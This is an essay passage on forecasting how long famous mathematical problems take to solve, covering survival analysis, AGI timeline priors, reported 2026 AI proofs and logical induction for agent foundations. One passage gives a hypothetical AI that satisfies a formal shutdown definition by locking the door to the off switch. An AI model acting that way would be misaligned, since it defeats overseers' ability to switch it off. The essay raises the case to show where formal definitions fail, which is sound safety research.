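This section considers six famous problems as they stood at the start of November 2026. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how the primes are spread among the whole numbers.

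| Problem | Stated | Solved | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| P versus NP | 1971 | open | 55 so far |
| Poincaré conjecture | 1904 | 2003 | 99 |
| Four-colour theorem | 1852 | 1976 | 124 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | open | 167 so far |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 1742 | open | 284 so far |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1637 | 1995 | 358 |

The median time for the three solved problems is 124 years, but two of the open problems had already lasted longer than that.

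In 1958 Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard way to include open cases in such a calculation. For each age at which someone solved a problem, we calculate what share of the problems that reached that age unsolved stayed open past it. Multiplying these shares up to a given age gives the estimated share of problems still open at that age, and the estimates for all ages form a survival curve.

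- Five problems reached 99 years unsolved (all except P versus NP, which is too young). Grigori Perelman solved one of them at that age, so 4/5 stayed open.
- Four problems reached 124 years, and 3/4 of them stayed open. The share still open is now 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.6.
- Only Fermat's Last Theorem reached 358 years, and Wiles's proof appeared at that age, so the share falls to 0.

The curve first falls to one half or below at 358 years, which is the median if we include the open problems. Dropping them lowers the median to 124 years. The calculation assumes that a problem's present age is unrelated to its difficulty. If mathematicians now state harder problems than they did in 1742, the younger open problems will last longer than the curve suggests.

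### The Riemann hypothesis in November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the proof was correct and that it proved the right statement.

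The Riemann hypothesis is therefore a solved problem that took 167 years. Three of the six problems reached that age and two stayed open, so the share still open falls to 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. The median falls from 358 years to 167. If we leave out the open problems instead, the median rises from 124 years to about 146, because the newly solved problem took longer than most of the other solved problems.

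Some people would not count the Riemann hypothesis as solved yet. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, the number theorist who improved Zhang's bound, noted that no human fully understands the proof. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize, and its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. On their view, the hypothesis is still open and the median is still 358 years. A forecaster who only wants to know when people will learn whether a statement is true can accept the certified proof.

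P versus NP is still open, and there appears to be no announced proof of Goldbach's full conjecture. (In 2013 Harald Helfgott proved a weaker version, which concerns sums of three primes.)

### A constant yearly chance

Six problems give a survival curve with only a few large steps. To get a smooth curve, forecasters usually assume that an open problem has the same chance of a solution every year. If r is the yearly rate, the share of problems still open after t years is

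exp(−rt),

and half of them have been solved after 0.693/r years, which is the half-life. With r = 0.01, for example, about 90% of problems are still open after ten years and 37% after a hundred. The half-life is 69 years and the average wait is 100 years. The average is longer because a few problems take several centuries. For rates as small as these, r is almost the same as the probability of a solution in a single year.

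The best estimate of r is the number of solved problems divided by the total number of years that all the problems, solved and unsolved, have been open. The six problems above have been open for 1,087 years in total. Three solutions give a rate of 0.0028 per year and a half-life of 251 years. Counting the Riemann hypothesis as a fourth solution raises the rate to 0.0037 and lowers the half-life to 188 years. P versus NP affects this estimate because its 55 years are part of the total. It had no effect on the Kaplan–Meier median because it has been open for less time than any of the solved problems took to solve.

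Under this model, a problem that has been open for a century is as likely to be solved next year as one stated yesterday. This is hard to believe when the list mixes easy and hard problems. Suppose half the problems have a yearly chance of 5% and the other half 0.2%. The average chance is 2.6% at first. After fifty years, people will have solved more than nine in ten of the easy problems but only about one in ten of the hard ones, so the average chance among the remaining problems is about 0.6%. The average falls even though each problem's chance stays constant, because a problem that has been open for a long time is more likely to be one of the hard ones.

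### Two forecasts for P versus NP

The estimate mentioned earlier, a roughly 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024, came from a December 2010 article in *New Scientist*. Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland based it on how long mathematicians took to solve 18 problems. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) describes the dispute that followed. A reader objected that the estimate used only solved problems, and someone argued in a letter to the magazine that past waiting times are a poor guide because there are now far more mathematicians with much better tools.

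Hisano and Sornette therefore collected a larger list that included open problems. Wikipedia listed about 160 conjectures, and they could date 144 of them. By January 2012, 60 of those 144 had been proved or disproved and 84 were still open. They found that the number of new conjectures on the list had grown by about 2% a year, roughly as fast as the world's population.

This growth makes conjectures look quicker to solve than they are. Most conjectures ever stated are recent, so few could have taken a century to solve. If each open conjecture has a 0.01 chance of being solved each year and the number of conjectures grows by 2% a year, the solved ones took 1/(0.01 + 0.02) ≈ 33 years on average, although the average wait for all conjectures is 100 years. By the same calculation, a third of the list should be solved at any given time. After Hisano and Sornette excluded conjectures with times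 below 20 years, where their list seemed incomplete, 42 solved and 80 open ones remained, so 34% were solved.

Hisano and Sornette simulated lists with different patterns of solution times and compared them with the real list. A constant rate of about 0.01 a year was the simplest pattern that matched. Three others, in which the yearly chance changes as a problem ages, matched about equally well. They warned that they had too little data for a firm conclusion, but their best guess was a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024.

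Nobody had solved it by then. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. The *New Scientist* forecast scores 0.25 and Hisano and Sornette's scores 0.17, while an 11% forecast would have scored 0.01. But a single outcome is weak evidence, because the lack of a solution was less than twice as likely on an 11% forecast (0.89) as on a 50% one (0.5).

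The way people seem to have calculated these probabilities is a bigger problem. Hisano and Sornette wrote that they had allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians. But their figure is the same as the one a constant rate gives over the 53 years from 1971 to 2024:

1 − exp(−0.01 × 53) ≈ 0.41.

Someone in 1971 could reasonably have used that figure, but by 2012 everyone knew that 41 of those years had passed without a solution. With a constant yearly chance, only the remaining 12 years matter:

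1 − exp(−0.01 × 12) ≈ 0.11.

The choice of model makes little difference here. A lognormal distribution, which Hisano and Sornette also fitted, gives about 12% for a problem already 41 years old. If the yearly chance was 1% in 2012 and then grew with the world's population, the result is about 13%. Getting a result near 41% requires counting years that had already passed. *New Scientist*'s 50% may have the same fault, since it would follow if half of the 18 problems had taken no more than 53 years.

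### Conjectures and ambitious technologies

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, made its own list of conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated it in 2020. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal reports that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years closely fits the Kaplan–Meier curve for this list. That is a yearly rate of 0.0059, or about 1 in 170, compared with Hisano and Sornette's 1 in 100. The two estimates are not independent, since both lists came from Wikipedia. Part of the difference may come from how AI Impacts fitted the curve. It used a spreadsheet function that works with logarithms, which can give a lot of weight to the far end of the curve, where few conjectures remain. AI Impacts had to leave out the last point, at 750 years, because the estimated share still open was zero, which has no logarithm.

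Lists of solved problems give much shorter times. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists 61 conjectures that mathematicians had proved since 1960. The researchers wanted to know whether proofs were coming faster, so they left out open and disproved conjectures. By the dates they give, the median conjecture took 33 years to prove. Someone who used only this list would expect a new conjecture to be proved within a working lifetime.

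Tom Davidson used the AI Impacts result for a different purpose. Working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, he wanted to estimate when people would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and as cheaply. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, published in 2021, set aside all details about how AI works and asked what chance of success one should have given the project in its first year. He compared AGI with four reference classes:

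| Reference class | First-year chance | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | about 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | most |
| Technologies that transform work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | weakly |
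| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least |

The upper limits in the middle rows come from how often large changes happen. Davidson assumed that history contains two developments comparable to AGI. AGI can't be more likely in a given year than a transformative development of any kind, so the rarity of such developments limits its chance. For the technologies that fields were working on in 2020, he assumed a total of ten and chose a limit low enough that he would not have to expect several to succeed within a decade.

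Davidson thought the data on conjectures were better than those for any other class, but he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. For the technologies he considered most relevant, he had only 11 examples, with a median of 75 years. He lowered his conservative estimate to allow for the fact that all 11 had succeeded. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best single figure, and wrote that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to his method, notes that the choice of reference classes greatly affects the conclusions.

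His ranking doesn't apply directly to agent foundations. Researchers in that field are trying to find definitions and prove theorems, so conjectures are a closer comparison for them than for people who build AI systems. But the technologies are a closer comparison than conjectures are in another way, because engineers often start with a vague goal and have to work out what would count as reaching it.

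To compare the estimates, we can convert each into a constant yearly rate:

| Estimate | Yearly rate | Half-life (years) | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, proved conjectures only | 0.021 | 33 | 19% |
| *New Scientist*, 18 solved problems | 0.013 | 53 | 12% |
| Hisano and Sornette, solved and open conjectures | 0.010 | 69 | 10% |
| Bergal, solved and open conjectures | 0.0059 | 117 | 6% |
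| Davidson, median of 11 successful technologies | 0.0092 | 75 | 9% |
| Davidson, optimistic (50% within 50 years) | 0.014 | 50 | 13% |
| Davidson, conservative (25% within 100 years) | 0.0029 | 241 | 3% |

The *New Scientist* row assumes that the 50% figure applies to the 53 years from 1971. Davidson's own first-year figures differ slightly from the rates in his rows because his estimate of the yearly chance falls after each year without success.

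The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule used an assumed 10% chance of solving a problem like agent foundations within ten years. The two estimates that include open conjectures are 10% and 6%, so that assumption was reasonable for conjectures.

### Why the lists mislead

Famous problems make the estimates too pessimistic. A conjecture often becomes famous because many people have failed to settle it, so a list of famous conjectures contains too many hard ones. Fermat's Last Theorem, the four-colour theorem and the Poincaré conjecture are among the eight slowest in Kang and colleagues' table. Their median is 124 years, almost four times the median for the whole table.

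Forgotten easy problems push the estimates in the same direction. A conjecture that someone proves within two years usually becomes an ordinary theorem, and nobody adds it to a list of conjectures. Hisano and Sornette suspected that their list lacked many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades. Their model implies that about 45% of the solved conjectures should have taken less than 20 years, but only 18 of the 60 (30%) did.

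Young open conjectures are missing too, which makes the estimates too optimistic. The same model implies that about 45% of the open conjectures should be less than 20 years old, but only 4 of the 84 were. Most conjectures that young haven't had time to become well known. Bergal suggested that old conjectures are also more likely to be remembered if someone solved them. A conjecture from 1850 that nobody solved or cared about may appear only in a journal nobody reads, and leaving it out removes more than a century without a solution from the total.

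The remedy is to use a list that someone made in advance. The Clay Institute chose its seven prize problems in 2000. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that only the Poincaré conjecture had been solved in the 26 years before Alpöge's announcement. Six problems stayed open for 26 years each and one for 3, which makes 159 years in total. One solution in 159 years gives a half-life of 110 years, close to AI Impacts' 117. Counting the Riemann hypothesis as a second solution cuts it to 55. Some people have also recently claimed to have solved a third problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. If one of these claims holds up, the half-life falls to about 37 years.

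The Clay institute fixed its list in 2000, before anyone knew which of the problems would be solved, so the list avoids the bias from forgotten problems. It still has the bias from fame, because the institute deliberately chose problems that had long resisted solution. Counting from 2000 is also fair only if the yearly chance of a solution does not depend on a problem's age.

The estimates are probably too low for today because the number of mathematicians has grown. A group growing at 1.8% a year, the rate Hisano and Sornette used for the world's population, becomes about twenty times as large between 1859 and 2026, and they thought the number of mathematicians had grown faster. A rate averaged over two centuries includes many years when hardly anyone was available to work on these problems. But the number of conjectures also grew, so there may not be many more mathematicians per conjecture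 than before. Doubling the number of researchers on a problem also doesn't necessarily double the pace, as Amdahl's formula shows.

The data on whether proofs have sped up are mixed. Kang and colleagues found no significant trend in the time to proof between 1962 and 2019. If each conjecture's yearly chance had risen steeply, the times should have become shorter, unless the problems also became harder. But in Hisano and Sornette's curves, solutions grow by about 3.5% a year and new conjectures by only 2%. That would fit a rising yearly chance, but solutions also tend to grow faster at first because they come after the conjectures. Both lists end before AI systems began to prove well-known conjectures, so we can't use either to estimate how much the yearly chance rose in 2026.

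A small sample makes an estimate much less certain, though it doesn't bias it in either direction. One proof changed the median of the six problems by 191 years. Before November 2026, the Clay list had a single solution, which is compatible at the usual 95% level with any half-life from about 20 years to more than 4,000. Hisano and Sornette's 60 solved conjectures would determine the rate to within about a quarter if the model were right, but they are too few to show which model is right. Their exponential and lognormal curves have similar half-lives, 69 and 67 years, but after 300 years the exponential leaves 5% of conjectures open and the lognormal about 10%.

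These biases matter more for a new conjecture than for a problem that able people have already worked on for ten years. Missing easy problems would badly distort a forecast for the new conjecture, but a forecaster looking at the older problem would want to leave out problems that were solved within a few years anyway. MIRI stated its agenda in 2014, so the slow conjectures that fill these lists are a better comparison for it than a full list would be.

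However, all the lists consist of conjectures, which are proof problems. Hisano and Sornette count a disproved conjecture as solved, because people then know the answer. A proof that no satisfactory definition of an agent exists would also be an answer, but it would leave agent foundations without the theory its researchers want. The yearly chance of an answer of either kind is therefore higher than the yearly chance of success.

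No comparable list of definition problems seems to exist, and anyone who made one would have trouble deciding how to count abandoned programmes such as cybernetics. A forecaster could record its definition of purpose as a problem that has been open for 83 years. It would be just as reasonable to count only the first thirty or so, because most researchers stopped working on the problem under the name "cybernetics" in the 1970s.

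## Allowing for AI systems that prove theorems

The historical rates come from lists of conjectures that end before AI systems could prove anything new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that the company's model GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, but he soon had to retract the claim. Less than a year later, another OpenAI model solved one of the Clay Institute's prize problems.

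### Attempts on Erdős's problems

Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom marks a problem "open" if he personally does not know a solution. GPT-5 found only published solutions that he had missed.

Erdős himself once posed a problem that had already been solved. He conjectured that any finite set of whole numbers in which all the differences are distinct can be extended to a "perfect difference set", a larger set with a certain regular pattern of differences. In October 2025 Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon showed that this fails for the set 1, 2, 4, 8, 13. They then learned that Marshall Hall had published a different counterexample in 1947, about thirty years before Erdős posed the question. They had ChatGPT write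 a proof of both counterexamples in Lean, and Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops the language, lists the result among the year's milestones. A forecaster would have wrongly recorded this problem as open for half a century.

To state a success rate, we also need to know how many attempts failed. Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) counted both successes and failures in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They gave an AI system the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. After automatic filtering, mathematicians graded 200 of its answers and found 137 wrong and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the correct answers addressed the question Erdős meant. The others relied on a misreading or loose wording in the problem. Eight of the 13 solutions were already in the literature, so the system apparently solved five new problems out of 700, or 0.7%.

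In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a much better-known conjecture, which Erdős had made in 1946. It concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a plane. Erdős thought that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and the model showed that it grows distinctly faster. Fortnow's defense of the difficulty of P versus NP came after this result.

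### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of density 1 that nobody can compress, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an outside force, such as stirring. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time.

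For the Navier–Stokes problem, the Clay Institute accepts a proof of any of four statements. A and B say that without an outside force the flow always stays smooth. C and D say that it can break down, and they allow a smooth force. With a force, we can choose a flow first and then use the equation to calculate the force it requires. If the speed becomes infinite, the required force normally does too, so it isn't smooth, as C and D require. A proof of C or D therefore needs a flow in which the huge terms cancel and leave a smooth force.

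OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company solved the problem. OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems, and they tried the model on all six that were still open. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

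The researchers ran many copies of the model as agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others that they can break down. The researchers also set easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of that problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later, the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

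A group of about 10,000 agents proved statements C and D on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. The flow in their proof is a vortex that spirals inward, shrinking and stretching as it speeds up, while its total energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

If all 10,000 agents had worked the whole time, they would have done about 100 years of work, but OpenAI started with roughly 100 agents, so the true total is lower. By Amdahl's formula, the steps that had to happen in order took less than four days, though the agents could draw on everything mathematicians had published about the equations since Leray.

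The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models write) on Navier–Stokes, and 300 billion on all the problems. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI spoke of "millions of dollars".

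The model solved one of the six problems, but we can't infer a success rate of one in six, because OpenAI moved agents off the other five. We know only that the model had not solved those five after a few days.

### Credit and checking

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked for nearly a year on closely related questions, with help from Codex and Claude. Hours before OpenAI's announcement on 8 September, they released a proof that a fluid without viscosity can break down under an outside force. Buckmaster said OpenAI had started only after hearing about their work, and he asked whether their drafts in Codex had reached the model.

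OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and it recognised their priority on the problem they had solved. It could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that OpenAI later said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system.

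The dispute also matters for forecasting. If OpenAI knew from the rumour which problem was close to a solution, part of the search took place before the 88 hours began. OpenAI says it tried all six problems and chose Navier–Stokes because its agents had succeeded with the Euler equations.

The Lean proof gave mathematicians confidence in the result from the first day, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) noted. On 11 September the Clay Institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Any prize is at least two years away, and OpenAI does not intend to claim it. Port adds in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that the prize rules contain nothing about AI.

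OpenAI's proof left open whether a fluid can break down with no outside force. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that it can. A key step depends on a file of numerical data that they did not release, so other mathematicians could not fully check the claim.

### The other five prize problems

The remaining problems stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Problem | Subject | State |
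|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | how the primes are spread | Alpöge and Claude found a proof, which the Lean community certified |
| Yang–Mills theory | the mathematics behind the forces between particles | OpenAI claims a solution, which a panel is assessing |
| P versus NP | whether checking is harder than solving | open |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | fractional solutions of elliptic curves | open, though OpenAI claims partial progress |
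| Hodge conjecture | shapes that polynomial equations define | open |

Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. Hindustan Times reported that he chose the approach, starting from a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and that Claude later supplied key steps he could not yet fully explain. Their work filled more than 250,000 pages. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) says the certified proof also covers a generalised hypothesis for one important family of functions, but not for all the functions to which mathematicians have extended it.

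Unlike the others, the Yang–Mills problem is partly a problem of definition. Physicists have used the theory for decades without a complete mathematical construction of it. A solution has to supply one and prove that its lightest particle has a mass above zero, and experts have to judge whether the construction is the theory that physicists mean. OpenAI asked the Nobel laureate David Gross to form a panel, which includes Arthur Jaffe, a founder of the Clay Institute, and has 1,147 pages to assess. According to *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026), the only known public information was the panel's own statement.

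### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each family answers one of those problems, the success rate is about 9%.

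That figure is too low if the model also solved problems that OpenAI thought too minor to publish, and too high if some of the proofs are wrong or only partial. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because they were so specific that hardly anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model could not solve.

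Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean by late November. Sutherland expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but also expected some errors, possibly serious ones.

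The release includes claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question in complexity theory, and of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis implies the weak form, so if the full hypothesis is true, the weak form is too, whether or not OpenAI's argument for it is sound. Other claims will take longer to judge. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

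### Historical rates after 2026

The two estimates that included open conjectures gave yearly rates of 0.0059 and 0.010. At those rates, mathematicians need 10 to 17 years to solve 9% of a list of open conjectures. OpenAI's model apparently solved the same share of its 4,000 problems in a single evaluation, using an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time per result. The comparison favors the model, because most of its problems were probably less famous than the conjectures on Wikipedia, and more famous problems tend to be harder.

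The Clay Institute's list is a fairer test because nobody chose it with AI in mind. Before September 2026 the list had one solution in about 159 problem-years (the number of years each problem had been open, added together). Between January and early December 2026, the six remaining problems added about 5.3 problem-years. At the old rate we would expect 5.3/159 ≈ 0.03 solutions in that time, and the chance of two or more is about 1 in 1,800. With only one solution to estimate from, the true half-life could have been as short as 20 years, but even then the chance of two or more would be about 1 in 70.

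So the historical rates are now much too low for proof problems that a computer can check. Two solutions in 5.3 problem-years give a half-life of under two years, but a sample this small is compatible with anything from about six months to 15 years. The rate is also unlikely to stay constant. A new model can quickly solve the problems within its reach, and the remaining ones are harder on average, so progress may slow until a better model arrives. P versus NP, one of the six problems that OpenAI tried in September, is still open.

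Lean still covers some fields better than others. A 9 September 2026 post on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog, Computational Complexity, suggested that few computer science theorems had Lean proofs because the formal proofs would be far longer than the human ones. But in November Anthropic and OpenAI both supplied Lean proofs of Valiant's conjecture, a computer science problem, so this obstacle may not last.

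### What a computer cannot check

Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic and earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in all of them.

A proof can pass every such check and still prove the wrong thing. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London proposed four questions to ask about any proof that someone has checked in Lean, which Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber* lists:

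1. Is the statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

Software can do most of the work on the last three, but people have to answer the first. Answering it was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Lean's main library already contained a one-line statement of it. Alpöge had not written that statement, and according to the Lean and Mathlib communities, experts had carefully vetted it.

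Nobody has written such a line for "agent" or "goal", and a plausible attempt could go badly wrong. Suppose a researcher defines a system that accepts being switched off as one that stops whenever someone presses the off switch. A system that locks the door to the room with the switch meets this definition, because nobody can press the switch. A proof that it does would pass every check in Lean. The 50 answers to Erdős's problems that were correct but missed his meaning had the same fault, and mathematicians noticed it because they knew roughly what he had wanted to ask.

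AI systems can still help with definitions. Researchers usually abandon a bad definition when someone proves something unwelcome about it. Jean Ville found the sequence that refuted von Mises's definition of randomness in 1939, twenty years after von Mises proposed it. An AI system that looked for counterexamples to each newly proposed definition might find one in hours. It could also prove that two definitions agree, use a definition to settle open questions, and build further theorems on it. These are three of the four marks of a solved definition problem.

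AI systems can also keep a large body of definitions consistent. Axiom Math had its agents translate the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry, into some 16 million lines of Lean. According to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the company's chief executive wanted to be sure the definitions did not "fight with each other". But human mathematicians had already chosen those definitions.

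The remaining test of whether a definition problem is solved is whether a reader can see why the definition captures the informal notion. By 1935 Church and Kleene had proved that two definitions of computability agreed, but Gödel was still not convinced that they captured the informal notion. An AI system might invent an argument as persuasive as Turing's, but Lean could not separate good arguments of that kind from bad ones. A model can make thousands of failed attempts at a proof and lose little, because Lean rejects them automatically.

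Mathematicians can also use a theorem without understanding its proof. Many results in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge's proof establishes them even though he can't explain all of it. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", as Hindustan Times reported. Separating the two is less useful in agent foundations, because MIRI pursued deconfusion to help people understand agency better, and a definition people don't understand can't do that. Researchers would also have to decide whether to trust a definition of safe behaviour from an AI system whose goals they were unsure about.

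Computers have already checked proofs in agent foundations. In 2016 Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein used Agda, a language similar to Lean, to verify versions of Löb's theorem, on which FairBot's cooperation depends. An AI system could well answer Levine's question about how long two copies of FairBot must search for proofs before they cooperate, because that question is precisely stated. No one appears to have announced an AI result on the field's central questions, which are not precisely stated.

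How much AI shortens a definition problem therefore depends on how the work divides. If finding the definitions takes d years, proving things about them takes p years, and AI makes the proofs k times faster, the total is

T = d + p/k.

If finding the definitions takes 30 years (d = 30) and proving the theorems takes 10 (p = 10), making the proofs a hundred times faster shortens the work from 40 years to about 30. If AI also halves the time needed to find the definitions, the total falls to about 15. The history of computability suggests that the proofs take less time than the definitions. Church proposed his definition six years after Hilbert and Ackermann's textbook, and he and others finished the main proofs within two more years.

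## Making the estimate for agent foundations

Since 2014, researchers in agent foundations have given exact definitions of several notions, but not of an agent. We can judge these definitions by four signs that a definition problem has been solved: independent definitions agree, readers can see why the definition fits the informal notion, the definition settles open questions, and other people build on it. The result determines whether a forecaster should record the field's central problem as solved or open.

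### Logical induction

The strongest candidate is logical induction, the criterion that treats a reasoner's probabilities for unproved statements as prices. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) defines exactly what it means to exploit those prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner must buy and sell at the current price while a list of proved statements grows every day.

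Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader spends a limited amount before the proof appears on the list. After that, each new share costs 50 cents and is worth $1, so the trader's profit grows without limit. To value shares in statements not yet proved, the researchers consider every way of labelling statements true or false that is consistent with the list so far. A trader exploits the market if the value of their holdings never falls below some fixed amount under any of these labellings, but has no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

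It isn't obvious that such prices exist, because the market includes statements about itself. One example is "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents". A trader who buys this statement below 50 cents and sells it otherwise makes a profit at any price. The definition therefore allows only strategies that change continuously with the price. A trader who buys at low prices and sells at high ones must then do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote a program that combines more and more traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader has no reason to trade. They proved that no single trader can exploit the prices it finds.

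If no fast method predicts the digits of π better than chance, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. A logical inductor also learns patterns before it has proofs. If a fast program can list an endless series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long its proof is. Otherwise a trader could keep buying the theorems for less than $1 and profit when they are proved.

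"Logical Induction" does well on the second and third marks. It lists 17 properties that people had wanted from a reasoner of this kind, some of them since 1950. The researchers designed their program to have two of these, being computable and being hard to exploit, and proved that ten more follow. Before 2016 nobody knew whether one reasoner could have all twelve. Another property requires confidence in a general law to approach certainty as the reasoner checks more examples, but no computable reasoner can do this while also becoming fully consistent in the limit. The program also runs far too slowly to use, and nobody can direct it to think about the statements that matter for a particular decision.

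A more serious weakness is that the criterion constrains only the long run. A market that meets it will still meet it if someone changes the prices on any finite number of days. A program can therefore post nonsense for a billion days, then sensible prices afterwards, and still be a logical inductor. The definition excludes reasoners who never learn, but we can't use it to judge whether a reasoner's probabilities are sensible today.

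On the first mark, logical induction compares badly with computability. Giving a Turing machine a second tape doesn't change which functions it can compute, but allowing only traders whose strategies take linear time gives a weaker criterion. "Logical Induction" uses polynomial time partly because it is mathematically convenient, and acknowledges that there was no consensus on what good reasoning about unproved mathematics should look like. In 2022 Paul Christiano and two colleagues looked instead for a procedure that estimates a quantity from a list of informal arguments about it. Nobody seems to have shown that the two approaches are equivalent.

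Some people have built on the criterion. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presented it to academic specialists in reasoning about knowledge. In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University, with MIRI's Abram Demski, extended related ideas from beliefs to choices.

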